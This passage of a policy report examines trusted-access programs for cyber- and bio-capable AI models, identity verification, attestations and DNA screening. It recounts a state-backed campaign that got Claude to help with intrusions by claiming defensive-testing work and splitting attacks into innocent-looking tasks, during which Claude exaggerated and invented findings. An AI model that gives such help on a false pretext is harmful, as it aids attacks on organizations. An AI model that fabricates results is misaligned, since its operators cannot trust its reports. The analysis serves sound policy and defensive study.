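The risk also grows with the number of members. If each had a 1% chance of such a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Limits on the number of users reduce each member's risk. Anthropic's current rule also reduces it by barring organizations from sharing their access with outside testing firms, which have to apply for themselves.

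### The US government's trusted partners

Until June, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which organizations to trust. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also provided for "trusted partners" to get early access. Under its terms, nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing of new models.

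Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the June 26 exemption let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Anthropic describes them as US organizations. Foreign members apparently had to wait a few more days because of their nationality, even if they had met Anthropic's security requirements.

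On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers at the government's request. O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve each one. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told officials about the partners' participation. The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that on July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

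These customers had early access for less than two weeks, which limits the benefit to them and the harm to everyone else. But the arrangement continued. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the matter, officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials express a preference and companies treat it as an instruction because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

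Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders could not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The order had already allowed the government to classify its method for deciding which models to cover.

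Companies wanted the status anyway. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described general confusion about the rules. A company seeking membership can't tell whether better security, better testers or a contact in the administration would help it get in.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on October 13. Neither the framework nor the criteria for partners seems to have been published by early December. The government still takes part in individual decisions, however, since Anthropic's current rules for Mythos 5.2 provide for a joint review of every application for Specialized Access.

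### Allied governments

America's allies also did not know how the framework applied to them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

Britain had already lost access once, when the June order interrupted AISI's tests of Anthropic's models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a more practical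 reason: the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

The practical reason has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in American networks would be dangerous if it leaked from a foreign laboratory. But AISI has long experience of handling such models, and a delay also deprives the United States of an independent check on them. British testing continued after the request. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a version with its cyber safeguards switched off, which is deeper access than ordinary customers get. But Britain's access now seems to depend on the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

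### Who a short list favors

Early access is worth money to a security company. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were on Anthropic's first list, and a smaller rival left off it had to compete using weaker models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favors companies that already have contacts at the developer, whether or not they would use the model best.

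The government's framework gives large AI developers a similar advantage. A large developer that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a small one has to guess what they require. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the framework. In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published.

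Small defenders had the most to lose from the short list. In June, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them. Companies everywhere rely on code maintained by open-source volunteers, but few of these volunteers have a security department or an annual report to show a vetter.

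Anthropic has tried to make up for this with money and indirect access. It gave $4 million to open-source security organizations in April and announced $35 million in credits for similar work in August. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes another fund, for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The price of the models has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. These measures and the open applications for Defense Access address much of the objection, though the applications opened only in October, six months after the largest companies got the model.

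The best reply to these complaints is that an open application process would have taken time to set up, and attackers could have used any delay once another developer released a similar model. Anthropic's first partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and by June Anthropic was saying that the main bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching flaws. More companies searching for flaws would not have removed that bottleneck, and might have overwhelmed volunteer maintainers with reports. Giving the maintainers more help probably would have eased it.

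A short list of organizations is also easier to monitor. If 200 organizations each gave access to 25 people, a developer would have 5,000 users to monitor instead of millions, and it would know which employer to call about a suspicious session. The employer can discipline or dismiss the person responsible, which is a stronger form of accountability than closing an account. Accountability is weaker where Anthropic allows zero data retention, meaning it does not store a customer's prompts and answers. Anthropic lets organizations that already have this exemption keep it in the program, so it may have less evidence of what some of its most trusted users did than it has for other users.

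Together, these replies justify a short list for the first weeks or months of a new capability. They become less convincing as other developers catch up, which Anthropic predicted in June would take six to twelve months. After that, refusing an honest defender does little to keep the capability from attackers.

They also do not address the objection that access could be decided for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally welcomed Trump's order, but warned in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the discretion it gives over trusted partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress gives the example of a White House that grants early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the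 Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. With the list and criteria secret, though, neither a company that lost access for political reasons nor an administration that chose fairly could prove it.

The government has a reason to keep some of the framework secret. If it published the exact tests that bring a model under review, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the criteria for trusted partners. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from a penetration-testing firm, and a criminal who reads that list still has to produce certified testers and client references. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. If both requirements also covered the choice of partners, a refused company would receive a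 reason it could contest, which it does not receive now.

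## Verifying individual users

A security researcher who works alone has no company registration or client references to support an application for access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, lets such people apply with a passport instead. Some of OpenAI's models then refuse fewer security requests from those who are approved. Identity checks are cheap enough to run on thousands of people, but they can only establish who those people are. As OpenAI's models have become better at cyberattacks, the company has given individuals a smaller share of the access the program offers.

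### From one identity check to two tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched the program in February alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Defenders and attackers can type the same request, so OpenAI's classifiers would sometimes hinder honest programmers. The program was meant to hinder verified users less often. OpenAI also expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to release similar models soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

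In April, a week after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that OpenAI would expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could analyze compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

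OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code exploiting the flaw. For a verified user, the same model wrote the code and a server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to that request, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it by breaking into a local test server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so it differed from GPT-5.5 more in what it would agree to do than in skill.

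OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
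| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused nearly all requests for the most dangerous security work. An impostor who got into Blue would therefore have gained help mostly with more routine work.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that approved customers could use it for common defensive tasks, while only certain partners got its most advanced abilities. OpenAI had said Blue users would get access later. By late November, only Blue users whose organization also had Red approval had received it, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, required Red.

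### What each tier requires and unlocks

The table combines the rules that OpenAI published in late November with its instructions for applicants.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | No application | Adults, organizations, governments | Businesses |
| What they must show | Nothing extra | Individuals: identity, a paid plan and a hardware key. Organizations: their security work and intended uses | Separate approval with stronger verification |
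| Models that refuse less | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Also GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialized cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins | Penetration tests, developing exploits |

Individuals have to secure their account before OpenAI will check their identity. They turn on a setting that disables passwords and text-message codes, and register two safer ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device they plug into a computer or tap against a phone. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard for these keys, points out that no phishing email can steal one. But a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

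An organization applies once for all of OpenAI's products, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. Its administrators then choose which employees or projects get access. Organizations have their own security requirements. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their existing login system resisted phishing. GPT-6 Cyber also works only from network addresses that the organization has registered.

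At every tier, users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. In May, OpenAI said it would keep blocking verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. Some safeguards remain even in Red.

Approval does not change a customer's data retention settings or grant zero data retention. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models where it could not see how customers used them. An organization with zero data retention can now use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, presumably so that the company can still look for misuse.

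### How an identity check works

OpenAI's applicants submit a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processes, according to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. Remote checks of this kind usually have four steps:

1. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card. Software reads the details and compares the layout, security features and check digits with what a genuine document of that type should have.
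2. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video. One program judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. Another calculates how similar the face is to the document photo and accepts any score above a threshold.
3. The verification company looks up the name and document number in databases, such as sanctions lists, registers of stolen documents and records of earlier fraud.
4. Software combines the results and approves the applicant, rejects them or sends the case to a human reviewer.

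Raising the threshold in the second step stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people whose passport photo is old or badly lit.

Passing an identity check is good evidence that the applicant is a real person whom the police could trace. It shows almost nothing about whether they have good intentions, because a penetration tester who plans to rob a client can pass with a genuine passport. It also can't show who will use the account later. Requiring a hardware key at login helps with that, as long as the owner doesn't give the key to someone else.

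### How often the checks are wrong

Face matching works very well on good photographs. In ongoing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best programs wrongly reject well under 1% of pairs of photos of the same person when set to accept about one impostor in a million.

A complete identity check does much worse, because people photograph shiny cards in bad light with cheap phones. In a study published in 2024, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues used 3,991 volunteers to test five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. One system that performed about equally well across demographic groups still rejected 10.5% of genuine users (±4.5 percentage points).

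Suppose 10,000 people apply for a program like Daybreak and 20 of them are malicious. If the check stops half of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10.5% of the honest ones, it turns away 10 malicious people and about 1,050 honest ones. The malicious share falls from 0.2% of applicants to 0.11% of those admitted. Letting rejected applicants try again would get many of the honest ones admitted, but it would also give impostors another chance.

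Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False matches, in which a program mistakes one person for another, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. False match rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. False rejections varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

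A false match in the second step helps the impostor. A criminal with a stolen Kenyan passport would therefore have a better chance of passing than one with a stolen Polish passport, which puts the Kenyan owner at greater risk of being impersonated. If a provider also compares each new face with those of banned users, a false match harms honest applicants directly by making them look like banned users.

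Algorithms have improved since 2019, but the 2024 test still found that one of the five systems rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. Two others showed no significant differences between groups, so a provider that measures these differences can choose a fairer product. OpenAI does not appear to have published error rates for its own check.

The World Bank estimated in 2022 that just under 850 million people lacked official identification, most of them in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. About half were children, who are too young for Daybreak, and few of the adults are likely to be security researchers. Among people who would apply, a larger problem is probably having a valid document that the provider does not accept.

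### Whether automated checks are fairer than hand-picking

OpenAI argued in April that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and planned to automate more of the process over time. Selection by hand favors people the company already knows and becomes impractical with thousands of applicants. With an automated check, all applicants answer the same questions, whether or not they have connections at the company.

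OpenAI continued to select participants by hand, though. Two days after OpenAI made this argument, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organizations, mostly large financial and security companies. Five of them, including JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike, were also among the 11 partners Anthropic had picked and named for Project Glasswing.

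The criteria are less objective than the argument implies. OpenAI tells applicants that it considers identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Software can verify an identity, but OpenAI does not explain what the risk considerations are. Judging how much someone could strengthen cybersecurity takes discretion and favors well-known researchers over beginners. This may be a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it is similar to picking users by hand.

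OpenAI acknowledges that Daybreak isn't available in every region but doesn't name the regions. Some applicants have complained online that the identity check rejects documents from dozens of countries where OpenAI sells its models, including Georgia and Moldova. Both are on OpenAI's list of countries where it offers its API. If the complaints are right, a Georgian researcher can pay for the ordinary model but cannot get the version meant for defenders, whatever their record. Such a rule is objective in that it treats every Georgian passport alike, but it provides very little information about the applicant.

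Mistakes in verification are hard to correct. On August 19, several approved users lost their access, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of people and asked them to verify again. Some failed the new check, and two said they were locked out after three attempts. Support staff said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result for one of them, who had used the program for more than a month.

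In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone companies pay to report flaws), reports that verification repeatedly failed with both a national ID and a passport. In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, another user describes being rejected before the system had examined any document. The user's free account may have been the reason, since individual access now requires a paid plan, but support confirmed that it could not explain the result.

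People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so these threads can't show how common such failures are. Some of the rejections may have been correct under stricter rules, but neither the applicant nor the support staff can find out whether theirs was. OpenAI has a good reason not to tell a forger which security feature exposed a forgery, but that reason doesn't apply to telling someone that their country or payment plan is ineligible. A reviewer with the power to correct errors would make the process less automatic and probably fairer.

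Some users were chosen by hand, without automated checks. In June, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, although *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that the company had judged the model to be below its own risk threshold. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Few people would object to helping Ukrainian hospitals and power companies defend against Russian attacks. The offer shows that choosing users by hand can be reasonable when the need is obvious and the company announces its choice.

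### The price of a false or borrowed identity

A cheap fake document can pass an identity check. In February 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported on a service that sold realistic images of identity documents for $15, and used one to pass the check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This one test doesn't show how often such checks fail. Entrust, a verification company that sells protection against document fraud, reported that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected in 2024. That figure excludes any forgeries it missed.

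Human reviewers are poor at detecting synthetic faces. In a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid, people distinguished real faces from computer-generated ones with 48% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Another group, which received training and feedback, reached only 59%. Image generators have improved greatly since then.

In 2023, NIST published tests of 82 programs designed to detect masks, printed photographs and other ways of fooling a face check. Some detected two or three types of attack well, but none detected every type.

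Instead of forging documents, a dishonest user can pay a real person to pass the identity check. The document and the face are both genuine, so even a check that caught every forgery would approve them. The security company CertiK reported in 2022 that people were selling this service to cryptocurrency fraudsters in more than 20 online markets, for as little as $8. Cambridge researchers found that passing a text-message check with an American phone number cost an average of $0.26 in the year to July 2025. On these figures, passing an identity check costs an impostor about 30 times as much as passing a phone check, but the price is still low.

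An account with Daybreak access would presumably cost more than $8, because the seller also needs a paid plan and a security key and must pass OpenAI's review. If it cost $200, the price might deter a bored teenager, but it would hardly deter a criminal group expecting a ransom of $1 million. AISI spent almost as much, $168, on a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against its simulated company.

Providers can make it more expensive to get around verification by limiting how often the same ID can be used. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* describes an earlier OpenAI check that let one ID verify only one organization every 90 days. Someone who wanted 1,000 verified organizations in 90 days would need 1,000 people, which would cost $8,000 at the lowest price CertiK reported. The larger obstacle is finding and managing so many people without one of them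 attracting attention.

Security keys make verified accounts much harder to steal, because a leaked password is no longer enough to get in. They do less to stop owners from renting out their accounts, because the owner cooperates with the renter. But the owner still has to hand over the key or stay available to use it, which makes it harder to sell access to many strangers at once.

### What a real name adds to deterrence

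Someone banned from an anonymous account can return by opening another. A verified user can't return so easily, because the provider can recognize the same document or face. The provider can also give investigators the user's name. In the United States, breaking into a computer to commit fraud carries up to five years in prison for a first offence. The threat of a ban or prosecution works only if someone notices the misuse, so it depends on monitoring after approval.

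Verification best deters people who have careers to lose and live in countries whose police cooperate. A penetration tester in Toronto who attacked a client through a verified account would risk prison and probably never work in security again. A hacker employed by the Russian state faces no such risk at home. Someone using a rented identity also faces less risk, because investigators will first reach the person who rented it out for $8, and that person may know nothing about the attack.

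This may be part of why OpenAI now keeps its strongest cyber models for organizations, which can discipline their own staff. In August it said Red was also open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply, though a few may still have access as exceptions. A freelance researcher with an excellent record has no employer to vouch for them and remains limited to Blue.

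## Relying on a declared purpose

Most trusted-access programs also ask applicants what they want a model for, since a passport can't show this. Applicants often answer with an attestation, a formal statement of their intended use. Attestations cost almost nothing to collect and don't depend on where the applicant was born, but a dishonest applicant can submit the same statement as an honest one.

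### What an attestation does

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form on which an organization describes its planned work and accepts extra contract terms. An approved organization may use the program only for the activities in its application. This limit is useful even if every applicant is honest, because a company approved for vaccine development can't later decide that the approval covers other work.

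The terms also set consequences for lying. A customer commits a material breach (a serious violation of the contract) by giving false or misleading information, or by failing to tell OpenAI in writing that an answer has gone out of date. OpenAI can then end access without a refund and go to court. If someone misuses the access and a third party makes OpenAI pay, the customer has to cover that amount, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. A university that signs therefore has a financial reason to find out what its scientists are doing.

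Lying to a private company is mostly handled under contract law, while lying to a government agency can be a crime. Lies connected with public money can also bring penalties under the False Claims Act, the US law on defrauding the government.

A declared purpose is much more credible if somebody else can confirm it. A penetration tester who says a bank has agreed to a test can supply a letter in which the bank names the systems, the dates and a contact person. The bank's confirmation is especially good evidence because the bank would be the victim if the tester were lying. A biologist who declares "vaccine research" can attach the approval of the biosafety committee that oversees such work at her institution.

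### What AI companies ask for

Shah and colleagues propose that Google DeepMind review access to dangerous capabilities under two policies: a use-case policy, which covers the purposes that justify access, and a user policy, which covers who may have it. They would also consider restricting users who often set off safety monitors. Keeping the two policies separate makes sense because a trusted hospital may ask for a capability it has no use for, and an unknown user may have a good reason for wanting one.

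Anthropic's program for security professionals relies on both evidence and unsupported statements. A testing firm can supply a contract or client reference, which is good evidence that it does real work but doesn't show that its next target has agreed to a test. An in-house red team's confirmation that its tests are authorized is only a statement.

In biology, OpenAI runs several programs for organizations:

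- **Trusted Access for Biology Research** covers OpenAI's general models. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organization, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The terms also refer to controls against insiders and a named person who oversees access, and they require the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.
- **GPT-Rosalind** is a model built for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, only eligible institutions doing legitimate research can get it.
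- **Rosalind Biodefense**, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build tools for pandemic preparedness, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports.
- **The special access program** in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls before it agrees.

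Checking whether a stated purpose fits an organization's mission takes little effort and catches careless liars, such as a marketing agency that says it studies viruses. It would not catch a malicious virologist at a real institute, whose stated purpose would fit the institute's mission.

### When a statement carries information

Suppose again that 10,000 people apply for a program and 20 of them are malicious. If all of them sign the attestation, the malicious share stays at 0.2%. Malicious and honest applicants are equally likely to sign, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the developer learns nothing from the signatures. Economists call statements that anyone can make this easily "cheap talk." If a few people do refuse to sign, they are probably honest applicants who dislike the terms.

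Now suppose the developer asks for a letter from the owner of the system to be tested, and that 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones can produce a convincing letter. The developer admits 8,982 honest people and two malicious ones, so the malicious share falls from 0.2% to about 0.02%. It also turns away 998 honest people.

How well a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. If a false statement is worth $50,000 to an applicant and exposure would cost them $1 million, lying loses them money on average once the chance of exposure passes 5%. If nobody checks statements, that chance is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

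Even a declared purpose that is worthless at first can become useful later, because the developer can compare it with what the user does. Honest testers and criminals both send requests that look like attacks, so these requests do little to tell them apart, but honest testers rarely target a company they didn't name. The table uses invented rates, in which 95% of malicious users and 90% of honest ones send requests that look like attacks, while 80% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones go outside the targets they declared.

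| Reason to reject or flag someone | Malicious people caught, of 20 | Honest people caught, of 9,980 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not sign the attestation | 0 | 0 | – |
| Could not produce a letter | 18 | 998 | 1.8% |
| Sent requests that look like attacks | 19 | 8,982 | 0.2% |
| Went outside the declared targets | 16 | 100 | 14% |

Relying on a declared purpose only works if the declaration is specific. If a user declares "tests of this bank's network in the first two weeks of March", a single request can contradict it, but hardly any request contradicts "security research". Penetration testers usually know their targets in advance, so they can be specific. Biologists often can't say where a project will lead, so OpenAI's list of approved biology uses is broad, ranging from vaccine development to "life-sciences diligence". The developer also needs to see the requests, which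 zero data retention makes harder.

### The hackers who posed as security testers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

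The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but the operators had to check the results because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it found, warned affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. Outsiders can't verify most of this because only Anthropic can see the accounts.

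The operators told this lie to the model in a prompt. According to Anthropic, they didn't have to sign anything or show a client's letter. The campaign is therefore good evidence that an unsupported statement can be enough to get dangerous help from a model, but weak evidence about formal attestations.

A signature would probably not have stopped them either, because a state-sponsored group has little to fear from a breach-of-contract suit. Requiring letters of permission would have been more of an obstacle, because the group would have had to forge letters from about 30 organizations, and a phone call to any one of them could have exposed the fraud.

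Anthropic eventually caught the group through its behavior, because the attack lasted so long. Claude was also sorting stolen data by its value as intelligence, which a tester hired to find weaknesses has little reason to do. A developer with a list of agreed targets might have noticed the mismatch sooner.

### How DNA suppliers check orders and customers

Companies that make synthetic DNA have faced the same problem for more than 20 years. A vaccine developer and an attacker may want the same genetic sequence, so a supplier can't use the sequence alone to tell them apart. According to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a supplier learns two things from an order: what the customer wants and who the customer is.

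Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how careful suppliers screen both orders and customers. Software compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a human expert accepts the order, rejects it or asks for a closer look at the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of suppliers, adopted a protocol in 2009 that requires every customer to give contact details and an institution. Customers who order regulated sequences must also state their intended use, and the supplier verifies these customers independently.

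US health officials have advised suppliers to check a customer's stated use by asking the biosafety officer at the customer's institution whether the research need is real. In 2023 they also told suppliers to watch for warning signs, such as a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job title. Most customers never have to justify themselves under this system, because the supplier examines a purpose closely only when the order itself looks dangerous.

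All of this was voluntary, and people have tested it. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name and the address of a London house to order a small piece of the smallpox virus's genome. A much larger test followed in 2023.

### The 1918 influenza orders

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, describe ordering pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and from the gene for the poison ricin. They sent the orders to 38 suppliers, with law enforcement's knowledge. They disguised the orders lightly enough that suppliers following US guidance should have been able to see through the disguise. According to an account carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the screening practices they tested date from October 2023.

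Suppliers had reason to question the customer in the experiment. The orders used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, an office as the delivery address, and the contact details of a nonprofit that had no laboratory. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped pieces. Only one of those asked for a third party to confirm that the customer had authorization, because it had recognized ricin. It sent the influenza pieces without comment. The pieces were legal to buy, and the researchers practiced joining only harmless equivalents.

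The experiment could not show which suppliers failed to recognize the sequences and which recognized them but chose not to ask. Several IGSC members later said they had done the latter. The pieces were legal and harmless on their own, and a supplier that delayed such orders to check whether the customer needed them for research would lose customers to less careful firms. A supplier also cannot see what the same customer has bought elsewhere. Claude had a similar difficulty in the hacking campaign, where each small task looked innocent.

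The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and that its members had screened correctly. That response is hard to reconcile with the pseudonym and the nonprofit's contact details. Even if the suppliers did know, a link with MIT makes a customer more credible but doesn't establish what the DNA is for, and almost no supplier asked anyone to confirm the purpose.

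Edison and colleagues ran a second test some weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken with the suppliers. They ordered undisguised influenza pieces from eight American firms outside the IGSC, and all eight shipped them without asking for authorization. The result is clear for these firms, but they are a small sample from the less careful part of the industry.

Both tests concern suppliers that mostly didn't ask about purpose, so they can't measure how often a false answer would get past a supplier that did. A better test would vary the customer. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's plan to do this in 2024 and 2025, with different kinds of customers ordering sequences with different levels of risk. Comparing the suppliers' responses would show whether a suspicious customer gets more questions than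 a credible one.

### From self-attestation to outside tests

The US government first tried to fix the problem by relying on another declaration. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers, from 2025, to buy only from suppliers that declared they were following its screening rules. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from an American advocacy group, argued that relying on suppliers' word had left dangerous gaps. It recommended audits and mock orders that tested how suppliers check customers as well as sequences. President Trump rescinded the framework in May 2025.

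Its replacement came on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the terms. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the suppliers through red-teaming. After a violation, a researcher can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

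These penalties are much heavier than the loss of an AI account, but they apply only to people who depend on federal money. The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a criminal would presumably buy through one of these. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but was unsure that the testers would get enough money.

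France's experience suggests that legal duties change what suppliers do. Edison and colleagues report that after France publicized its rules on certain DNA pieces in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers became much more likely to adopt screening tools, though the same firms had earlier turned down free ones. The paper gives no figures for this, and Esvelt founded the organization behind one of the free tools, but the explanation is plausible because a law that binds every supplier removes the fear of losing customers to a rival that asks fewer questions.

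AI developers have the same worry about rivals. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reproduces the letter, which calls for suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. Such a law would also help the AI companies, because a supplier could still stop someone who had lied to a model and got its help.

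### Students, independent researchers and journalists

Evidence of purpose usually comes from an institution, so many of the 998 honest people turned away in the invented example would probably lack one. The approved uses in OpenAI's biology terms include supervised education, so a student can qualify if a university supervises the work. But a student with their own project has no biosafety committee to approve it and no authority to sign for the university.

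Some researchers have an institution but not the right kind of account. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complains that researchers in some countries pay for ChatGPT themselves because their universities have no budget for it. The help system kept telling the researcher that an organizational workspace was needed, and the researcher felt forced to switch to another company's AI. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it seems reasonable for OpenAI to accept an institutional website, ID card or email address, as the researcher proposed. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some scientists.

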